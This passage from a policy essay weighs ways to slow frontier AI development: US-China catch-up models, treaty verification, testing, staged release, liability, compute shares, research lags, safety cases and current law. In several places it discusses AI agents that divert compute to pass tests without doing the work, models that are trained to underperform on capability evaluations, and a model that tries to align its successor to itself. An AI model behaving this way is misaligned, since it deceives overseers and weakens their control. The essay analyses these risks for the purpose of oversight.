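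Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains how catching up could take longer than the lead itself. A follower makes some progress through its own research and some by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. If u is the ratio of copied progress to original progress when the leader stops, catching up takes

lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

If the follower gets four-fifths of its progress by copying, u is 4, and it takes about 12 months to close a six-month lead. Nobody has measured the true share, but Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimates.

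If those estimates are right, America could slow down a great deal without losing its lead. In Gan's example, it could cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to just under 1 percent and stay ahead, because China's own research would be slow and there would be little new to copy. But if China had as much computing power as America, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

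A pause by America alone could also reduce the danger considerably. In Gan's example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month American pause lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. A joint pause can last longer, however, and a 24-month one lowers the chance to 7 percent.

These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes developing it, even a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. This is a strong reason to include safety research in any agreement, because a pause that makes only American AI safe would leave everyone exposed to an accident with Chinese AI.

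Gan's results are compatible with Lifland's view that the American lead is far too short, because a year can be long enough for a useful pause but too short to make superintelligence safe.

### Whether there is a race to win

The American government's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and makes global dominance its goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both and reject the premise that countries are in a race. They argue that AI has no finish line, so a country that gets ahead gains only a temporary advantage.

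They also argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use these exchanges to train their own models.

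If much of China's progress comes from copying American work, slowing American development would slow China too, which weakens the usual objection to acting alone. Preventing leaks would also matter more than the size of America's lead, and better security could give America more time without making its models more capable.

But competitors can race without a finish line, as the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* do whenever being ahead is profitable enough. A temporary military advantage could tempt governments to race too. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race can start one, as each country comes to see the other's investment as a threat.

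Their argument is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself, since a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. They doubt this because technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and because shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader. They wrote in May, before the acceleration that Amodei attributes largely to AI helping to build its successors. The acceleration hasn't proved them wrong, since American companies still seem to be only months ahead, but it makes a lasting lead harder to dismiss.

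### What an agreement has to verify

An agreement between America and China would have to let each country discover cheating in time to respond. Under Plan A, the countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited facilities.

Timing matters as much as access. If China cheated, America would have to notice and restart its own programme before China caught up. This gets harder as a pause goes on if both countries keep adding chips, because a cheater can then advance faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would therefore be adequate at the start but too slow a year later.

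Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat to deter one. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if they race. With a probability d of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2,

which requires d to be at least 32 percent. That would be enough for governments that calculate as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. When failure could be catastrophic, most people would want much better odds.

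Inspections cost more as the time available for detection shrinks, because inspectors have to work faster. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, the countries never sign it. If both countries also commit to equal safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, because compliance becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of these periods.

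These dates depend on payoffs that Gan invented, so they don't show how long a real treaty would last. The explanation for why the treaty eventually fails is more reliable. As computing power grows, inspectors have less and less time. Most of that problem would disappear if the countries also stopped adding chips. This supports Forethought's preference for limiting chip production, which would also give inspectors something physical to count.

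## What policymakers can do

The earlier formulas for the number of undetected systems and the harm they do combine into one product:

N × q × m × r × h × T.

The first three factors give the number of undetected misaligned systems that developers release each year, r × h is the damage each one does in a month, and T is the number of months before somebody stops it. If the factors are independent, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, so a government can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. However, reducing T by finding a fault sooner doesn't help if the fault's first effect is an irreversible catastrophe.

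| Instrument | What it mainly changes | Cost in delayed gains | What a regulator must observe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | Miss rate | Sound systems held back | The model before release | The tests can't find the fault |
| More public testers | Miss rate | Almost none | The model before release | Too few skilled recruits |
| Embedded evaluators | Miss rate, time until discovery | Little | Internal models and records | Evaluators depend on the company |
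| Staged release and withdrawal | Time until discovery, harm per failure | Weeks for most customers | Use and incidents | Harm is irreversible |
| Liability | All of them, through incentives | Products that firms withhold | Nothing until harm occurs | Damage exceeds the firm's assets |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Systems released, share misaligned | Slower improvement | What the chips are doing | Total computing power grows |
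| Lag on models used for AI research | Systems released | Slower improvement, mostly when progress is fast | Which models do research | Firms disguise research |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever creates most risk | Varies with the danger | Nearly everything | The estimates are wrong |
| Pause | Systems released | All improvement while it lasts | Any frontier training | Progress resumes faster than before |

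### Tests that can stop a release

Suppose a government agency tests every system that has passed its developer's own tests, and catches half of the remaining misaligned ones. In the example with 20 systems a year, the number of undetected misaligned systems falls from 0.4 a year to 0.2. If the agency wrongly holds back a tenth of the sound systems, it delays about 1.6 of them a year. But if existing methods can't detect 15 percent of misaligned systems, the agency can't get the number of undetected misaligned systems below 0.3 a year without new methods of its own, however long it tests.

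A government testing body also needs enough time to evaluate models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models. If CAISI finished half of its evaluations in time, and developers held back every misaligned model it found, the number of undetected misaligned systems would fall only to 0.3 a year.

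Congress could prohibit developers from releasing a model until its evaluation is finished. Developers would then want a well-staffed agency and might be willing to pay fees to fund it, as drug companies do. But an understaffed or hostile agency could delay a sound model indefinitely. A deadline that testers can extend when they find something suspicious would limit both premature releases and indefinite delays. It would also avoid some of the last-minute approvals that seem to have caused problems at the FDA.

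More public testers would be worth the money even if they found no extra faults. In the earlier example where existing models kept spreading, halting improvement for a year cost the United States just under $100 billion a year, or about $270 million for each day of delay. An extra $1 billion a year for testing would pay for itself if it shortened the wait for new models by four days. Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because AI companies want the same people. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

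Embedded evaluators can examine what happens before and after a formal test, including how a company uses its models internally, but they may depend on the company they are judging. Suppose five evaluation firms miss 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 percent of misaligned systems. If every developer picks the most lenient firm, an average of one misaligned system enters use undetected each year. If a regulator assigns the firms at random, the average falls to 0.5. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed federal framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators for this reason, and would bar those with financial ties to the developer.

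### Finding faults sooner

A developer can release a model to a few customers first, watch how it behaves, then extend access. This helps most when faults are easy to notice but slow to fix. Suppose a fault would appear 1,000 times a day if everyone had the model, the developer notices it after ten appearances, and tracing the cause and withdrawing the model takes another ten days. The fault would appear about 10,000 times after a full release, but only about 110 times if 1 percent of customers had the model. Nearly all of the reduction comes during the ten days after the developer notices the fault.

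Staged release requires the developer to act on what the trial reveals. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users and released it anyway. A regulator could require developers to specify in advance which findings would stop a wider release.

A duty to report incidents does less than it seems to if the deadline is counted from the day the company discovers the incident. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would publish regular reports on their overall risk, and according to The Decoder they would also tell a federal agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. But Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, then nine days to tell them, so a 15-day rule would have changed nothing even if it had covered the tip. A duty to regularly search records of tests and internal use would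 shorten T more. It would take some computing power and wouldn't delay any release.

#### Liability

The possibility of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to reduce every factor in the formula, including those a regulator can't see. Liability doesn't require a court to understand a model before its release, or a sound model to wait for permission. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough.

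One reason liability law isn't enough is that a company can't lose more than it owns. A precaution that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent would be worth $50 billion a year to society. But a company with $1 trillion in assets would save only $5 billion a year in expected damages, so it would reject the precaution if it cost $6 billion a year. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, because insurers would inspect companies and charge careless ones more, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

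Liability based on reasonable care also has a gap where testing is weakest. If no existing test could have found a fault, a court may decide that the developer did nothing wrong. Companies would then have little reason to develop better tests unless courts expected them to.

### Why market incentives may fall short

Companies lose money when their AI agents waste computing power on something other than their work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether the market therefore punishes misalignment by itself. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

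In his model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power. The agent spends some of it on useful work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. It values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, though each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score. The agent stops diverting when

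R × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

R is the share of profits the firm expects to keep after allowing for a disaster that would hit every firm. The right side is the score from one more unit of diversion. A higher ψ means the agent cares more about its score, and b₀ controls how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal.

Prices push AI agents back towards useful work. When agents across the whole economy divert computing power from that work, firms have less for human workers to do and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each unit of useful AI work more profitable. Suppose a 1 percent increase in useful AI work raises output by 0.4 percent. If agents halved their useful work everywhere, the return on the next unit would rise by about 52 percent, a strong incentive to do more.

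The risk of a shared disaster weakens this incentive. Pinter assumes that diversion makes such a disaster more likely, and that a disaster destroys profits but not the agents' scores. If the same diversion raised the chance of losing half of all output from zero to 60 percent, R would fall to 0.7 and the return on useful work would rise by only about 6 percent. Diversion can then sustain itself, because agents that expect a disaster care less about profit and divert more, which makes the disaster more likely. With the same technology, the economy could settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

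Firms also build too much AI capacity in the one-sector version of the model, because each owner takes the overall danger as given even though its own agents add to it. Under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off. Shifting some money from capacity to verification, which makes diversion less attractive to agents, could also help. But paying for more verification without reducing capacity might not help, because wages would rise and useful AI work would become less profitable.

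Pinter's results don't justify a general tax on AI. In his example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to one industry and lowers it when applied to the other. His estimate of the present danger is reassuring, but the evidence for it is weak because he relied on frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates implied little diversion and little added danger from shared risk. His economic model also omits the race between AI developers, which gives them a further reason to neglect safety.

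#### When rules do damage

Critics of the employees' letter feared that rules would protect the leading companies. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 5 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion, but 0.1 percent for one that brings in $50 billion. Governments could reduce this harm by exempting companies far behind the frontier and by providing public testers, so that newcomers wouldn't have to buy their own evaluations.

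Rules can also discourage useful products. This damage is harder to see than delay, because a regulator can't count the models that developers never start when approval looks too uncertain. Both objections apply most strongly to case-by-case approval and less to reporting duties or public testing. They are reasons for clear criteria and deadlines, but they don't remove Pinter's shared danger. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals for regulation have so far had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

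### Four ways to limit speed

The AI Futures Project has proposed four limits on the speed of AI development, which it drew up in about a week and calls tentative. It suggests starting with the simplest limit and moving towards the most precise.

The simplest option is a stopgap pause, in which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies might prepare for the pause by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run during it.

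#### Shares of computing power

Under a more lasting rule, companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities, compared with 50 percent at full speed in Gan's scenario. Customers' share would rise from 45 percent to at least 70 percent, so existing models could become cheaper or faster while better ones were delayed.

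Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with the 25 percent reserved for safety research. A company that used it for capabilities would then be paying for work that also helped its rivals. But companies might avoid using their real systems in safety experiments, for fear of revealing how those systems work. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent, letting auditors approve some secrecy, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

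A developer could also disguise training as serving customers. An outside firm could use a model to generate training data and send it back to the developer, or the developer could train on records of customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both, and auditors with access to company systems would check for violations.

A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies add chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5 percent of the total will equal today's 50 percent after about 20 months. Most of the extra time would come while models were still fairly weak, but the group thinks slowing down matters most later, so it would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Companies might then train models to do badly on those measurements, so auditors would have to check for that too.

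#### A lag on models that do research

The AI Futures Project offers another rule as an alternative to the minimum shares for customers and safety. Companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. If the best permitted model's usefulness for research depends only on its age, waiting reduces it by these amounts:

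| Wait before use in AI research | If usefulness doubles every year | If it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 10% |
| 90 days | 16% | 50% |
| 6 months | 29% | 75% |
| 9 months | 41% | 88% |

Policymakers could require developers to wait before relying on a new model for research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would give up fairly little by accepting this rule, because it would have much less effect if they were right. The public would also usually get to use a model before its developer used it for research, and outsiders could find faults during the wait. And a misaligned model would have less opportunity to pass its aims on to its successor.

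Auditors would have to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, which is harder than checking when its training ended. Exceptions for safety research would be useful, but companies could exploit them. The lag also would not address the risk from misaligned models already used for other work.

#### A ceiling on risk

The most ambitious option is a legal cap on how much risk a company may create. Several outside assessors would get employee-level access and estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies are each allowed to create an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of roughly 1 percent a month.

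A one percent risk per month is enormous by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that figure per hour, and the outcome would be much worse. The group chose this limit because it thinks a lower one may be unattainable if America slows down alone.

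The choice of assessors could decide the result. If four of them put a company's risk at 0.2 percent a month and a fifth put it at 10 percent, the simple average is about 2.2 percent and the company must slow down. If the government drops the fifth, the company is far below the limit.

### The dispute over safety cases

A risk ceiling depends on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Someone other than the author judges each safety case. Last summer the AI Futures Project called a well-run system of this kind its best guess at the ideal form of regulation. In November it published an essay by Alek Westover that argued against using safety cases now to set the pace of AI development.

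The argument for risk ceilings is that speed is only a rough proxy for danger. A limit on computing power treats careful and reckless companies alike. Under a risk ceiling, companies would slow down most when the danger was greatest, and a company could move faster by making its systems safer. It might choose an AI design that is ten times less efficient but easier to understand, pay for extensive monitoring, or give a named person the authority to withdraw a model. If it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it would have to withdraw the model and fix the problem, whereas a limit on computing power would let it carry on at a slower pace.

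Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that such a rule might act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may not work as well as expected. The comparison fits when AI is improving rapidly. If the monthly risk doubles every month and assessors need two months to reach a decision, a company at the 1 percent ceiling when they start will be at 4 percent when they finish.

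Judging only whether a model is safe to deploy also overlooks the risk that someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods behind it, even if the company never deploys it. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would prove that it is serious. Westover fears that a late pause would leave governments too little time to negotiate an agreement. He adds that companies might avoid releasing models, or testing them on tasks where they could misbehave, because bad results would hurt their case.

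His other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe, even in theory. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they would probably approve dangerous models. Suppose a tenth of models are dangerous, and assessors approve 80 percent of those and 95 percent of the safe ones. About 8.6 percent of approved models would then be dangerous, compared with 10 percent of all models. Approval would mean very little, but it might reassure the public.

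The AI Futures Project had acknowledged several of these problems. It warned that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and that a malicious government could use vague judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power applies equally to everyone, so favouritism is easier to spot. Westover also worries that safety cases could delay AI for so long that an adversary builds it first. This is compatible with his fear of lax approval, since unreliable assessors can make both mistakes.

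Some of Westover's objections apply only to the narrow version he describes, in which auditors judge each deployment. The version from last summer covers everything a company does, including training, internal use and plans for surprises, so assessors could count a model as dangerous before anyone deployed it. They could also take weak security into account, though the group admits that assessors who look only a short way ahead may neglect theft. The strongest objection, that nobody can yet judge a safety case reliably, applies to both versions. AuditBench's best tool missed 42 percent of planted faults, so an assessor can't infer much from an audit that finds nothing.

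For now, Westover would rely on rules that are easier to check. Companies could face a six-month lag on models used for AI research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that work, or a cap on the computing power they devote to it. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop better ways to assess risk. He would then like to see an international ban attempted, or perhaps Plan A.

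The two proposals are more similar than their titles suggest. Last summer's proposal also put the risk ceiling last, after rules that need less preparation. Safety cases could be useful in the meantime if they could only add restrictions. A bad safety case would stop a model, but a good one wouldn't exempt a company from the lag or the cap.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's recent proposals combine several of these instruments. In an earlier essay, he explained that safety advocates had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws because little else seemed possible. By June he was asking for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he added limits on speed. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes the five principles.

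| Principle | What it would require | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Time until discovery |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block | Miss rate |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to safety practices and risk controls | Miss rate, time until discovery |
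| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait before a much stronger model can help build its successors | Systems released |
| Pacing the frontier | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Systems released |

The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. This matters because several of this year's worst incidents happened before or apart from any release. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that blocking decisions follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

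The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, so a regulator would have to decide how much of this to allow. A waiting period avoids that question by restricting which models may help with research. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that may grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Even if models became twice as useful for research every three months, a 14-day wait would reduce the best permitted model's usefulness by only a tenth.

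To keep China from catching up, Amodei would combine these rules with tighter controls on chips and remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against companies that train on American models' answers. These measures would have to work, because America can slow down only while it keeps its lead.

### What the rules require in December 2026

American policy on frontier models currently relies on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that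 the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

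Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the auditors are good, the Accord could lower the miss rate and shorten the time until discovery, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

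Some state laws require more disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

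The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. Lawyers disagree about which incidents must be reported, because the Act's definition was written for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. A narrow reading could exclude the early warnings regulators most need, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying on the definition's wording alone could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty.

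China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with regulators, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules mostly cover content and exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so regulators learn little from them about the internal models that matter most in a race. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

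| | Testing | Disclosure | Power to stop a model | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary audits | Reports to the company's board | None | None |
| California | Companies describe their own tests | Public reports, incidents to the state | None | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Companies describe their own tests | Public reports, incidents to the state | None | None |
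| European Union | Mandatory evaluation by the developer | Incidents to regulators | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| China | Security assessment of public services | Filing with regulators | Suspension of a service | None |

A mandatory test can delay one release, but none of these rules limits how fast capabilities may improve. The existing limits on speed are voluntary. Besides its 14-day wait and delayed training run, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, as Constantin reports.

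Congress may do more after Democrats take control of both houses in January. One academic told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, while another thought Republicans might now cooperate on safety. The two parties would also have to settle whether a federal law should replace state laws, a change Amodei mostly opposes.

### When companies agree to slow down

Without a law, companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but in the United States this might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A joint promise to postpone better models resembles such an agreement.

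If AI companies agreed to slow development for the sake of safety, that motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. They would be making much the same argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where a professional body claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

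Official encouragement doesn't solve the problem either. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval could not have given oil companies immunity for their scheme. The companies that signed the Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Discussing shared tests and incident reports at those meetings carries fairly little legal risk, since courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against any harm to competition. Discussing training schedules and release dates is much riskier.

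Each company can legally slow down on its own, and companies can jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, but that wouldn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress can fully protect companies from antitrust suits. An exemption could cover agreements on the pace of frontier training and the use of models for AI research, while leaving agreements on prices, wages and customers illegal. It should require companies to file any agreement with a regulator, because companies that can legally delay better products will sometimes be tempted to do so for profit.
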